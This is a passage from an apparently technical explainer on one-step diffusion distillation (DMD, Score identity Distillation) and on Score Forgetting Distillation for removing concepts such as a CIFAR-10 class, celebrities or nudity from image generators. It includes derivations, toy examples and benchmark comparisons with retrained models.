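∇D = E[ w(t)·(s_fake(z) − s_real(z)) · ∂z/∂θ ], summed over noise levels,

where s_real is the teacher's score and s_fake is the score of the generator's noised images. The formula is simple because of a cancellation. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(z) − log p(z) over the generator's noised images. Changing θ moves those images, which contributes the difference in scores. It also changes the density q at each fixed point, but this contributes nothing on average because a density always integrates to 1. Training therefore needs two scores and never the densities themselves, which nobody can compute for images.

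In the toy example, suppose the generator starts at N(4,1). At σ = 1 the fake score exceeds the teacher's by 2 everywhere, so each update shifts all the outputs left by the same amount and preserves their spread. If the outputs bunch too tightly around 0, the fake score points toward 0 more strongly than the teacher's, and subtracting it pushes the outputs apart.

The added noise blurs the distributions of generated and real images until they overlap. Without it, the generator's images early in training may lie where real images never occur, which can make the KL divergence infinite and the teacher's score unreliable. The noise doesn't reduce accuracy, since two distributions that match after equal Gaussian blurring must have matched before it, as *DiffRatio* (2025) proves.

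Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, used the same gradient to distill Stable Diffusion. Their method, DMD, cut the time per image from 2,590 to 90 milliseconds. However, they found that the gradient alone could miss part of the distribution. Suppose the teacher generates cats and dogs equally often, but the generator produces only cats. Near a cat image with little noise, the two scores agree, so the update is close to zero even though the generator never produces dogs. This is because a score doesn't change when the density is multiplied by a constant, so it doesn't show how common cats are overall. The scores differ noticeably only at high noise, where the distributions of cats and dogs overlap.

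DMD addressed this problem by adding a regression loss. Yin and colleagues ran the teacher's full sampler in advance to collect pairs of starting noise and finished image, then penalized the generator when it turned the same noise into a different image. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, DMD reached an FID of 2.62 with both losses, 5.61 without the regression loss and 9.21 without the KL loss.

### Why the fake score network must keep learning

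The teacher stays frozen because its distribution doesn't change. The generator's distribution changes with every update, so a fake score network that was accurate a thousand steps ago describes a generator that no longer exists. Diff-Instruct, DMD and their successors therefore alternate between two updates. One trains the fake score network on fresh outputs, with the ordinary denoising loss

‖x_fake(z) − x‖²

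where x_fake(z) is its estimate of the clean image. The other moves the generator using the new scores.

Training fails even in one dimension if the first update is skipped. If the fake score network remains fitted to N(4,1), the difference in scores remains 2 wherever the generator goes, so the outputs move left, pass 0 and keep going. The problem is milder if the network is updated but learns too slowly. The generator then overshoots and swings back once the network catches up.

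When Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) removed the regression loss from DMD in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, the average brightness of the generated images kept fluctuating. They attributed this to the fake score network lagging behind the generator, and updated it five times for each generator update. On ImageNet, this restored DMD's original quality without any noise–image pairs. For SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, making pairs for 12 million prompts would have taken about 700 days on one A100 graphics card, over four times the computation of their entire training run.

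The improved method, DMD2, also added a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish generated images from real photographs. Training the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real can correct errors in the teacher's scores. DMD2 reached an FID of 1.28 on ImageNet, but its training again requires real images.

### Score identity Distillation

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Score identity Distillation*, replaced the KL divergence with a Fisher divergence, the expected squared difference between the two scores:

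L = E[ ‖s_real(z) − s_fake(z)‖² ]

The expectation is over the generator's noised images. Both divergences are zero only when the distributions match, but they weight errors differently. For N(4,1) against N(0,1), as σ rises from 0.1 to 3, the KL divergence falls about tenfold, from 7.9 to 0.8, and the Fisher divergence falls about a hundredfold, from 15.7 to 0.16. Without reweighting, the Fisher divergence therefore gives much more weight to low noise levels than the KL divergence does. Both DMD and Score identity Distillation (SiD) offset such differences with weights that adapt to each noise level.

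The KL and Fisher objectives differ more in how hard they are to minimize. The KL gradient requires only the current value of the fake score. The Fisher objective squares a term containing the fake score, so its gradient also depends on how that score would change if the generator changed. The fake score network doesn't provide this information.

Zhou and colleagues show that ignoring the problem can prevent the generator from learning. In their example, the generator produces N(m,1) and the fake score network is fitted to N(k,1). At σ = 1 the score difference is −k/2, and its square is k²/4. This does not depend on m, so the gradient with respect to m is zero and training never changes the generator, even when k equals m. Ignoring the problem also failed on CIFAR-10.

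Their solution starts by rewriting the loss in terms of clean-image estimates. With a = 1, and with x_real(z) as the teacher's estimate, the Fisher divergence at one noise level is

L = E[ ‖x_real − x_fake‖² ] / σ⁴

A perfect fake score network outputs the average of all generated images x that could have led to z. Replacing one x_fake in the square with x itself therefore leaves the expected loss unchanged:

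L = E[ (x_real − x_fake)·(x_real − x) ] / σ⁴

Now the generated image appears explicitly, and the gradient survives when training holds the fake score network fixed. In the toy example it is k/4, which moves the generator toward 0. On CIFAR-10 this version produced recognizable images, but they were too dark. Zhou and colleagues then subtracted α times the version that had failed, which gives the loss they used:

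loss = (w/σ⁴)·[ (1 − α)·‖x_real − x_fake‖² + (x_real − x_fake)·(x_fake − x) ]

The derivation justifies both ingredients when the fake score network is perfect, but α was chosen by experiment, and values between 0.75 and 1.2 usually worked best. At α = 1 the first term vanishes, and with a perfect fake score network the expected value of the remaining term is zero for every generator. Only its gradient is useful, so a falling loss isn't evidence that the student has learned.

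SiD also computes gradients through both the teacher and the fake score network. This restores the Jacobian that DreamFusion dropped, but requires more computation per step than Diff-Instruct or DMD.

The main experiments used EDM, a diffusion model for small images, as the teacher. The table gives FIDs, with the teacher's number of network passes per image in brackets. All the students use one pass, and the SiD column shows the better result of α = 1 and α = 1.2.

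| Dataset | Teacher | SiD | Diff-Instruct | DMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without labels | 1.97 (35) | 1.92 | 4.53 | 3.77 |
| CIFAR-10, with labels | 1.79 (35) | 1.71 | 4.19 | 2.66 |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 1.36 (511) | 1.52 | 5.57 | 2.62 |
| FFHQ, human faces | 2.39 (79) | 1.55 | – | – |
| AFHQ-v2, animal faces | 1.96 (79) | 1.63 | – | – |

SiD beat its teacher on every dataset except ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small errors that a multi-step sampler accumulates, which the student avoids because it learns by matching scores and never runs the sampler. The margins on CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much, given FID's weaknesses, but SiD's lead over the two KL methods is large. Training progress was fast at first and then slowed. In one ImageNet run, FID fell from 153.5 to 10.8 over the first million generated images and reached 3.07 after 50 million.

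### Adding text prompts

EDM has no text prompts, and Stable Diffusion works poorly without classifier-free guidance. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Score identity Distillation for Data-Free One-Step Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore had to decide where to apply guidance with two score networks. DMD had guided only the teacher. Zhou and colleagues also guided the fake score network, both while it learned from the generator's images and while it supplied scores for the generator's update, using the same scale throughout. They reasoned that guidance during training weakens the fake score network's own response to the prompt, and that the generator compensates by following the prompt more closely. They called this long and short guidance and named the method SiD-LSG.

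With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the teacher, the one-step student reached an FID of 8.15 on COCO captions at a guidance scale of 1.5. The teacher scored 8.78 with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 3, and DMD scored 11.49. The student generated an image in 0.09 seconds, compared with 2.59 seconds for the teacher.

Raising the scale from 1.5, which gave the best FID, to 4.5 doubled the FID to 16.59. But it also raised the CLIP score from 0.304 to 0.317 and, in all four categories of prompt, the score from a model trained to predict human preferences. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real photographs the student covers, fell from 0.53 to 0.34. An engineer who distills a model this way therefore has to trade variety against fidelity to the prompt, even when not removing any concepts.

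### What each method needs

| Method | Score of the generated images | Images needed besides the student's own |
|---|---|---|
| SDS | Not learned | None |
| VSD | Fake score network | None |
| Diff-Instruct | Fake score network | None |
| DMD | Fake score network | Noise–image pairs made by the teacher |
| DMD2 | Fake score network, updated five times as often | Real images |
| SiD and SiD-LSG | Fake score network | None |

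Papers call the methods in the "none" rows data-free, meaning that they train without images. A text-to-image student still needs prompts, which SiD-LSG took from an existing dataset. Training without images is a practical advantage for concept removal because the engineer doesn't have to collect or keep pictures of what is being removed. Score Forgetting Distillation, which adds a forgetting loss to SiD, keeps this advantage.

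A student trained without data still inherits the teacher's weights. In DMD and SiD, the generator and the fake score network both start as copies of the teacher, and *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) describes the same initialization in its study of copying by few-step students. A student distilled to avoid a concept therefore starts with weights that helped the teacher generate it.

### Few-step students in 2025 and 2026

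Yin and colleagues found SDXL hard to distill into a one-step generator, so DMD2 used four steps. After each step but the last, the sampler adds fresh noise to the generated image and passes it back to the generator. Earlier methods had trained the generator on noised real images, which differ from the inputs it receives during sampling, and this mismatch hurt quality. DMD2 trains the later steps on noised outputs from the generator's own earlier steps, so the training inputs resemble those it receives during sampling.

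*Few-Step Diffusion via Score identity Distillation* (2025) applied SiD to the same setting, and Zhou and colleagues later extended it to flow-matching models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Their four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has an FID of 21.10 in the results table and 20.57 in the text, compared with 20.81 for the 28-step teacher and 26.11 for Stability AI's own four-step version. The result for FLUX.1-dev was worse, at 27.86 compared with the teacher's 22.89. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to guidance, because FLUX takes the guidance scale as an input and has no separate unconditional prediction, while their method explicitly combines the prompted and unconditional predictions.

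They also varied the noise levels used to train the student. Training only on the noisiest third gave attractive images with little fine detail or variety. Training on the middle third gave more detail but added a dull haze. Training on the least noisy third failed to give reasonable images.

KL methods have also scaled to larger models. *SenseFlow* (2025) applied distribution matching to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, and its four-step FLUX students ranked first and second on five of six measures against other four-step versions. Neither the KL nor the Fisher divergence has proved clearly better. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) extends the KL approach to a wider class of divergences, and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats the KL and Fisher objectives as two choices within one framework,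 then uses the KL version to generate text.

Current work also revisits the fake score network. DMD2 and few-step SiD use one such network for all the student's steps, although the images after step one and step four have different distributions. *Data-free Multistep Diffusion Distillation* (2026) estimates the scores separately for each stage and produces a single student that can run with different numbers of steps. Developers already release few-step versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, so concept removal has to work on distilled models as well as their teachers.

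## September 2024: the objective and algorithm of Score Forgetting Distillation

In score distillation, the teacher's and student's scores each depend on a prompt, and the mathematics allows the two prompts to differ. Score Forgetting Distillation (SFD), which Chen and colleagues released in September 2024 and presented at ICLR in 2025, gives both models the same prompt for retained concepts, as in SiD. For the concept to be forgotten, it gives the student the forget prompt and the teacher the replacement prompt. Distillation and forgetting happen in the same training run, which produces a one-step generator.

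### One loss with two prompts

SFD uses the same three networks as SiD. The frozen teacher computes s_real(z, c), and the fake score network learns s_fake(z, c), the score of the generator's noised images for prompt c. For any two prompts c₁ and c₂, Chen and colleagues define

L(c₁, c₂) = E[ w·‖s_real(z, c₁) − s_fake(z, c₂)‖² ]

where w is a weight that depends on the noise level. The generator makes an image for c₂, the training program adds noise to get z, and the teacher evaluates the same z under c₁. The loss is zero only when the generator's images for c₂ have the same distribution as the teacher's images for c₁.

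Let c_k be a retained prompt, c_f the forget prompt and c_r the replacement prompt. The retain loss is L(c_k, c_k), which is the SiD objective for that prompt, and the forgetting loss is L(c_r, c_f). In the CIFAR-10 experiment, airplanes are the forget concept and automobiles the replacement. The generator produces an image for the label "airplane", the teacher computes the direction that would make the image a more probable automobile, and training changes the generator to reduce the difference between the two scores.

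Concept Ablation trains on images of the replacement concept, while SFD trains on the generator's current outputs for the forget prompt. These outputs show the forget concept early in training and mostly the replacement later.

Scoring the generator's own images also helps to catch leftovers. DMD's cats-and-dogs problem arose because such a loss can miss what the generator fails to produce. A leftover airplane is the opposite case, because the generator does produce it. Suppose that 99 percent of the toy generator's outputs for the forget prompt come from N(0,1) and 1 percent still come from N(4,1). At z = 4 and σ = 0.1, the fake score is about −0.1 and the replacement score is about −4, so the loss is large where the leftovers are. A real teacher probably gives a weaker signal at such low noise, because the best way to denoise a barely noised airplane is to return an airplane, whatever the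 prompt. Most of the correction presumably comes from higher noise levels.

### From a constraint to two weights

Chen and colleagues first state the task as a constrained problem:

minimize over θ: E[ L(c_k, c_k) ], averaged over retained prompts

subject to: s_fake is the true score of the generator's noised images, and L(c_r, c_f) ≤ C₀

The constant C₀ is the largest forgetting loss the engineer will tolerate. The problem has two levels because each candidate generator θ has its own correct fake score network, which must itself be found by training.

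They then relax the problem in two ways. They move the forgetting constraint into the objective,

minimize over θ: λ·E[ L(c_k, c_k) ] + μ·L(c_r, c_f)

and they update the fake score network a little at a time, alternating with the generator, instead of training it to completion for every θ. The relaxed version is much easier to run, but it gives up the explicit guarantee. The engineer now chooses λ and μ, and nothing in the training loop checks whether the forgetting loss has fallen below a chosen C₀.

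The importance of the weights λ and μ depends on how well the generator can treat the prompts separately. If it can produce any distribution for each prompt, both losses can reach zero at once, and every positive choice of λ and μ has the same solution. At the other extreme, suppose the toy generator can only shift both means by the same amount. It starts with the correct means, 0 for the replacement and 4 for the forget concept. Equal weights would then give means of −2 and 2, which is bad for both prompts. With μ at a hundredth of λ, the forget mean would only fall to 3.96, so the model would forget almost nothing.

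For CIFAR-10 and STL-10, Chen and colleagues used λ = 1 and μ = 0.01. Real generators evidently separate the prompts well enough for these values to work. The Adam optimizer may also help. It divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so weights used only for the forget label can still change at nearly full speed. For Stable Diffusion, they set both λ and μ to 1.

### Lemma 1

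The forgetting loss is as hard to differentiate as SiD's loss, for the same reason. Lemma 1 extends SiD's remedy, a rewritten loss in which the generated image x appears explicitly, to two different prompts:

L(c₁, c₂) = E[ w·(a²/σ⁴)·(x_real(z, c₁) − x_fake(z, c₂))·(x_real(z, c₁) − x) ]

Here x_real and x_fake are the clean-image estimates that correspond to the two scores, and the dot between the brackets is an inner product.

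The proof takes three steps:

1. Write the squared difference as (s_real − s_fake)·s_real minus (s_real − s_fake)·s_fake.
2. The density of the generator's noised images is an average of Gaussian bumps, one around each scaled image a·x. When the second product is averaged over z, the fake score can therefore give way to the score of the single bump that z came from, −(z − a·x)/σ².
3. Tweedie's formula turns s_real + (z − a·x)/σ² into (a/σ²)·(x_real − x), and turns the difference between the scores into (a/σ²)·(x_real − x_fake).

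The second step requires z and the fake score to belong to the same prompt, c₂, but places no condition on c₁. The algebra holds if the teacher's score is any reasonable function of z, so it still holds when another concept's score is swapped in.

The loss used in training subtracts α times the original squared form from the Lemma 1 form:

loss(c₁, c₂) = w·(a²/σ⁴)·[ (1 − α)·‖x_real − x_fake‖² + (x_real − x_fake)·(x_fake − x) ]

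with x_real evaluated at c₁ and x_fake at c₂. The weight w cancels the factor a²/σ⁴ and divides by the average absolute difference between x_real and x, which stops badly wrong images from dominating the updates.

### Why subtract a term that fails?

The toy example shows why the loss that the objective subtracts doesn't work alone. Let a = σ = w = 1, and let the generator for the forget prompt produce N(θ,1), so that θ is its only adjustable weight and the mean of its output. The replacement is N(0,1), and the generator starts at θ = 4, near the forget concept.

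The replacement score is −z/2 and the true fake score is −(z − θ)/2. They differ by θ/2 for every z, so the true loss is θ²/4 and its gradient is θ/2. Minimizing this loss would bring the mean to 0, as intended.

As in SiD, if the fake score network is held fixed at mean k, the naive squared form is k²/4, which has no gradient in θ. The Lemma 1 form is kθ/4, which equals the true loss, θ²/4, when k = θ. Its gradient at that point is θ/4, half the true gradient. The other half would come from the change in k as θ changes.

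This example from Zhou and colleagues doesn't show why subtracting the naive form helps, because subtracting a zero gradient changes nothing. The reason becomes clear when the generator's spread is also wrong. SFD's generator begins as a copy of the teacher, and its first images are the teacher's clean-image estimates from pure noise at σ = 2.5. For the forget concept in the toy example, these estimates have a mean of 3.45 and a variance of only 0.12, because a denoiser's estimate from pure noise is close to the average image.

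The table gives the gradient with respect to the generator's mean for three such distributions at σ = 1, when the fake score network fits the generator perfectly but is held fixed during training. A positive gradient moves the mean toward 0.

| Generator's outputs for the forget prompt | True gradient | Naive form | Lemma 1 form | Lemma 1 minus naive (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 3.45, variance 0.12 (copy of the teacher) | 1.72 | −1.36 | 0.18 | 1.54 |
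| Mean 4, variance 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean 4, variance 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When the outputs are too alike, the naive form pushes the mean away from the replacement, and the Lemma 1 form barely moves it. Subtracting the naive form from the Lemma 1 form recovers most of the true gradient. At α = 1.2, the value used for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the first row comes to 1.81, slightly more than the true gradient. When the outputs are too varied, the subtraction removes a useful push, but the result still has the right sign. Using the subtraction therefore assumes that the generator's images are more likely to be too similar than too varied. Chen and colleagues justify it more cautiously, as a way to avoid harmful gradient directions and perhaps make up for the missing dependence of the fake score on the generator.

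Chen and colleagues also tried a variant, SFD-KL, that avoids the issue by replacing the Fisher divergence with the KL divergence used by Diff-Instruct. Its update is the fake score for c_f minus the teacher's score for c_r, backpropagated to the generator's weights. In the toy example at σ = 1, the KL divergence is also θ²/4, and its gradient is the full θ/2 even with the fake score held fixed. SFD-KL also needs less time and memory. On small images, Zhou and colleagues found that SiD took roughly 30 percent more time per update and 50 to 70 percent more memory than Diff-Instruct. Chen and colleagues still kept the Fisher version as their main method because it did better on most of their measures.

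### The training loop

Algorithm 1 in the SFD paper runs as follows:

1. Copy the teacher's weights into the generator and the fake score network.
2. Pick a retained prompt c_k at random. Generate one image for c_k and one for c_f.
3. Add noise to each image, drawing a separate noise level for each.
4. Update the fake score network to recover both clean images, each under its own prompt, with weight λ on the retained image and μ on the forget image.
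5. Pick a new retained prompt, generate two fresh images and add noise again.
6. Update the generator with λ·loss(c_k, c_k) + μ·loss(c_r, c_f).
7. Return to step 2 until the generator has produced a set number of images.

Only the generator remains after training. The training loop uses no photographs and never runs the teacher's slow sampler. Each training image takes one network pass, which is much less compute than in ESD or SDD, although a complete run needs many more images.

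In step 4, the fake score network learns what the generator produces for "airplane", which is less and less often an airplane. DMD2 updated its fake score network five times per generator update so that it could keep up with the generator. SFD updates each network once per round, but in two of its three settings the fake score network has a learning rate three times the generator's.

| Setting | DDPM, small images | EDM, small images | Stable Diffusion |
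|---|---|---|---|
| Images per update | 128 | 256 | 8 |
| Images in the whole run | 6.4 million | 20.5 million | 100,000 or 300,000 |
| α | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| μ, with λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Generator's learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Fake score network's learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.000003 |

DDPM is the older and simpler of the two small-image models. At 128 images per update, 6.4 million images amount to 50,000 updates. Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments on four Nvidia RTX A5000 graphics cards. The pseudocode uses η for the α in the equations, and its list of inputs swaps the descriptions of the generator's λ and μ, although the loss uses them as above.

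### Distilling first and forgetting later

A full SFD run distills the whole model again for every concept to be removed, which is wasteful if removal requests arrive one by one. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a two-stage variant. The first stage distills the teacher into an ordinary one-step generator with no forgetting loss, and the second starts SFD from that generator. Only the second stage has to be repeated for each later request.

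The CIFAR-10 experiments used 50,000 updates of plain distillation followed by up to 50,000 of SFD. They raised the weight on forgetting from 0.01 to 1 for both the generator and the fake score network, on the reasoning that a generator that already produces good images can prioritize forgetting. They also turned off the moving average of the generator's weights, which would have smoothed the updates and delayed their visible effect.

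All the Stable Diffusion experiments start from SiD-LSG, an existing one-step generator distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The forget prompts for celebrities are just their names. The replacement prompt for "angelina jolie" is "a middle aged woman", the counterpart of the one for Brad Pitt.

### Nudity without a named replacement

Nudity has no obvious replacement prompt, and a single word covers too little of the concept. Chen and colleagues listed 12 human subjects, such as "woman", "couple" and "portrait", and 27 keywords, such as "topless" and "erotic". They made each forget prompt by pairing a random subject with a random keyword, in either order, which gives 648 possible prompts.

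For the target, they adapted negative prompting, a common trick in which a user lists unwanted things and the sampler steers away from them. It puts the score for the unwanted words in place of the unconditional score in classifier-free guidance. With K standing for all 27 keywords joined by commas, the teacher's target becomes

target = s_real(z, K) + ω·(s_real(z, c_f) − s_real(z, K))

At ω = 1 this is the teacher's ordinary score for the forget prompt, so nothing changes. Larger values of ω move the target away from what the keywords K describe but keep the subject, which appears in c_f but not in K. A student trained on the prompt "topless woman" should therefore learn to draw a clothed woman.

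The target depends on the guidance scale and on how the keywords relate to the prompt. Suppose the forget prompt corresponds to N(4,1) in the toy example, and the keywords alone to a more extreme N(8,1). At ω = 2 the target is −z/2, the score of the harmless N(0,1). At ω = 3 it is the score of a distribution centred on −4, past the harmless one. If the keywords correspond to N(4,1), the same as the prompt, the two scores cancel and the target remains the forget concept at every ω. Adding the subject to one side and 27 keywords to the other avoids that cancellation, but no equation determines how far the target should move.

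The keywords also determine what counts as nudity. They include "bikini", "swimsuit" and "private setting", so the training pushes the model away from ordinary beachwear as well as explicit images. A developer who wanted to remove only explicit images would need a different list.

### What the student takes from its teacher

When SFD removes a class or a celebrity, the training loop never computes the teacher's score for the forget concept. The forgetting loss uses the teacher only under the replacement prompt, and the retain loss uses it only under retained prompts. Nudity removal is an exception because it evaluates the teacher on the forget prompt. For a removed celebrity such as Brad Pitt, one might conclude that no knowledge of him passes from teacher to student.

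But that knowledge is already there when training starts, because both trainable networks begin with the teacher's weights. Chen and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 generator initially produces airplanes for "airplane". The fake score network likewise starts with the teacher's score for the forget concept, so the first gap between the scores in the toy example is −z/2 + (z − 4)/2 = −2, the teacher's replacement score minus its forget score. In the two-stage variant, the generator is fully trained to produce the forget concept in a single pass before the forgetting stage begins.

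Chen and colleagues don't examine what this implies for erasure, so what follows is an inference. The objective constrains only the generator's outputs, and no term rewards removing its inherited ability to generate the forget concept. Redirecting the prompt may be an easier way to lower the loss than removing that ability. The generator could reach zero loss on every training prompt and still be a short distance in weight space from a model that generates Brad Pitt.

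Experiments on language models support this worry. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean, the student that started from bilingual weights learned it much faster than the oracle, while the other learned at about the oracle's pace. The same happened when the material to be forgotten was multiplication and division. Both students had the same targets, so the difference came from their starting weights.

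SFD corresponds to the student with inherited weights. This analogy suggests that a clean target is not enough to remove a concept, but it is imperfect, since an image generator that learns from scores over tens of thousands of updates may overwrite more of what it inherited.

Results from other distillation papers suggest that starting the generator from random weights would work poorly. *DiffRatio* removed the teacher's scores from one-step training altogether but still had to start from the teacher's weights, because the features they contain, learned across many noise levels, kept the generator from collapsing onto a few outputs. *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation for Better One-step Generators* (2024) trains students that are smaller than the teacher and so can't copy its weights. These students first need an extra stage in which they learn to match the teacher's scores on noised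 real images, and without it training does not reliably converge.

That extra stage suggests a possible compromise, in which an engineer could pretrain a fresh network on only the retained concepts and then run SFD from there. The student would start with useful features and without direct training on the forget concept, but the engineer would need suitable images and a lot more computing power. Lee and colleagues tested a compromise that needs less computation on language models. They partly randomized the weights of a model that had already undergone unlearning, then repaired it by distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

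### Is the target really a retrained model?

An ideal retrained model and an ideal SFD student would both reproduce the original distribution for retained prompts that don't involve the forget concept, so SFD's equations fit the stated aim of matching a retrained model on those prompts. The two models would behave differently on the forget prompt.

*SalUn* (2023), which proposes an unlearning method that updates only the weights most relevant to the forget data, also retrained a CIFAR-10 diffusion model without airplanes. Given the label "airplane", the retrained model generated unrelated images, whereas an SFD student should generate automobiles. Both outcomes count as successes under unlearning accuracy, so a high score doesn't show that SFD behaves like a retrained model.

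Retraining does not reliably prevent the unwanted content either. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Moderating the Generalization of Score-based Generative Model*, removed every 3 and 7 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a diffusion model on the rest. The model still produced shapes that closely resembled 3s and 7s. A face model trained on no images of people with bangs also generated people with bangs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that retraining fails as a standard for these models. That conclusion is too strong if the purpose is to remove the influence of particular data, but fair if it is to keep certain content out of the outputs.

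The two aims also differ for prompts that evoke the forget concept without naming it. A retained prompt might describe a film that Brad Pitt starred in. The original teacher may well generate his face, and the retain loss trains the student to do the same. A retrained model would have had no pictures of him to learn from. Similarly, in the toy example, if an ambiguous retained prompt gives N(0,1) half the time and N(4,1) the other half, a perfect SFD student still draws from N(4,1) half the time. The forgetting loss doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the forget prompts the engineer wrote down. Shared weights might spread the forgetting to related prompts, but the retain loss works against this for the prompts it covers.

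SFD needs a concept that someone can name. Chen and colleagues cite the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law as part of the motivation for unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues point out that a request under that law concerns a person's data and may have nothing to do with what a model outputs. Someone who wants a single family photograph removed has no forget prompt or natural replacement to offer. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) make this objection to concept unlearning in general, because existing techniques need a prompt, class or distribution to steer toward, and a request to delete individual training images doesn't supply one.

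## What the Score Forgetting Distillation experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested SFD on small labelled photographs, where it was practical to retrain a model without the forget class, and on Stable Diffusion, where they could compare SFD only with other erasure methods.

### Removing one class of photograph

Chen and colleagues trained one DDPM model on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, then removed one class from each model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. STL-10 has larger pictures, which they shrank to 64 pixels, but only 13,000 labelled ones, including the test set. On CIFAR-10, they removed airplanes and used automobiles as the replacement.

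To measure unlearning accuracy, the researchers fine-tuned the image classifier ResNet-34 on the same photographs. It correctly labelled about 95 percent of CIFAR-10 test images and 96 percent of STL-10 test images. They computed FID only for the retained classes, comparing generated images with the real training images of those classes. They also reported recall and precision, where precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in a feature space.

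| Dataset | Model | Unlearning accuracy (%) | FID | Precision | Recall | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 98.5 | 7.94 | 0.642 | 0.520 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ESD | 91.21 | 12.68 | 0.771 | 0.385 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Selective Amnesia | 85.80 | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SalUn | 99.96 | 11.25 | 0.781 | 0.318 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SFD | 99.64 | 5.35 | 0.659 | 0.547 | 1 |
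| STL-10 | Retrained | 97.54 | 26.52 | 0.557 | 0.453 | 1,000 |
| STL-10 | ESD | 92.01 | 39.32 | 0.523 | 0.290 | 2,000 |
| STL-10 | SalUn | 99.31 | 20.78 | 0.571 | 0.542 | 2,000 |
| STL-10 | SFD | 99.02 | 18.82 | 0.554 | 0.405 | 1 |
| STL-10 | SFD, trained with guidance | 99.64 | 15.32 | 0.598 | 0.355 | 1 |

Selective Amnesia penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for what the model should keep. On CIFAR-10, both Selective Amnesia and ESD failed to remove a noticeable share of airplanes. SalUn erased slightly more than SFD, but its images of the other classes had twice the FID of SFD's.

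The last column suggests a flaw in the comparison. The samplers all took 1,000 steps, so 2,000 passes imply that ESD, Selective Amnesia and SalUn used classifier-free guidance, which takes two passes per step, while the retrained model did not. Guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety, which fits the high precision and low recall of ESD and SalUn on CIFAR-10. Their use of guidance probably explains some of SFD's lead over them in FID. When Chen and colleagues trained SFD with guidance on CIFAR-10, its FID rose to 7.27, still well below SalUn's 11.25.

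Most of the visible forgetting happened between updates 10,000 and 20,000 of 50,000. FID on the retained classes fell quickly at first and then more slowly, much as it does in ordinary SiD.

### How one pass can beat a thousand

The student makes images in a single pass but has a lower FID than a retrained model that takes 1,000. It learns from the original teacher rather than the retrained model and, like the SiD students that beat their teachers, avoids the errors that build up in a multi-step sampler. The original teacher was also trained on all ten classes, and the photographs of the forgotten class may have improved its images of the other nine.

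The retrained model is not an upper limit on image quality either. On STL-10, SalUn also beat it without any distillation, scoring 20.78 against 26.52 (lower is better). *Score Distillation Beyond Acceleration* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one-step students that surpass their teachers when the teachers have learned from blurred, masked or noisy pictures. That supports the general idea that a distilled model can surpass its teacher, but the result may not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose photographs are clean.

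A fairer comparison would distill the retrained model too. Chen and colleagues didn't do this, but Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, for a related method that removes images by example. They retrained EDM, the stronger of the two small-image models, on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and trucks. The retrained model had an FID of 2.26, and its one-step student had a worse FID of 2.82. With flow matching the gap was larger, with 3.93 for the retrained model and 5.12 for the student. Distillation therefore doesn't reliably improve FID.

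SFD's advantage over retraining may also depend on a weak teacher. When Chen and colleagues repeated the airplane experiment with EDM, the FID fell from 5.35 to around 3.1, a value Leonov and colleagues read from a bar chart. The retrained EDM scored better, at 2.26. The comparison is rough because the two groups removed different classes and the retrained model takes no labels, but it suggests that retraining would give better image quality if both methods used EDM.

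### Why 99.64 percent isn't deeper erasure than 98.5

SFD's unlearning accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about a point above the retrained model's, probably because the classifier misclassifies a few of the retrained model's unrelated images as airplanes. SFD generates automobiles instead of airplanes, and automobiles look less like airplanes than birds do, for example. A generator that had only redirected the label, and could still generate perfect airplanes, would get the same score as one that had lost the ability.

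Work on unlearning in image classifiers treats the retrained model as a target to match. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model as over-forgetting if its accuracy on the forgotten images falls below the retrained model's, a difference that an outsider could detect. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) also scores methods by their closeness to retraining. SFD still does well by that standard on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy differs from the retrained model's by 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for SalUn, 7.3 for ESD and 12.7 for Selective Amnesia. But on STL-10, the guided version of SFD is further from the target than the unguided one, although its accuracy is higher.

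The classifier fails to recognize 3.4 percent of real CIFAR-10 airplanes, so even a model that had forgotten nothing could have an unlearning accuracy of about 3 percent.

### Forgetting after distillation

The two-stage variant forgets much faster. After about 1,500 updates on CIFAR-10, it reached an unlearning accuracy of 99.5 percent and an FID of 5.73. Chen and colleagues describe this as more than a tenfold speedup, not counting the 50,000 updates of ordinary distillation that come first.

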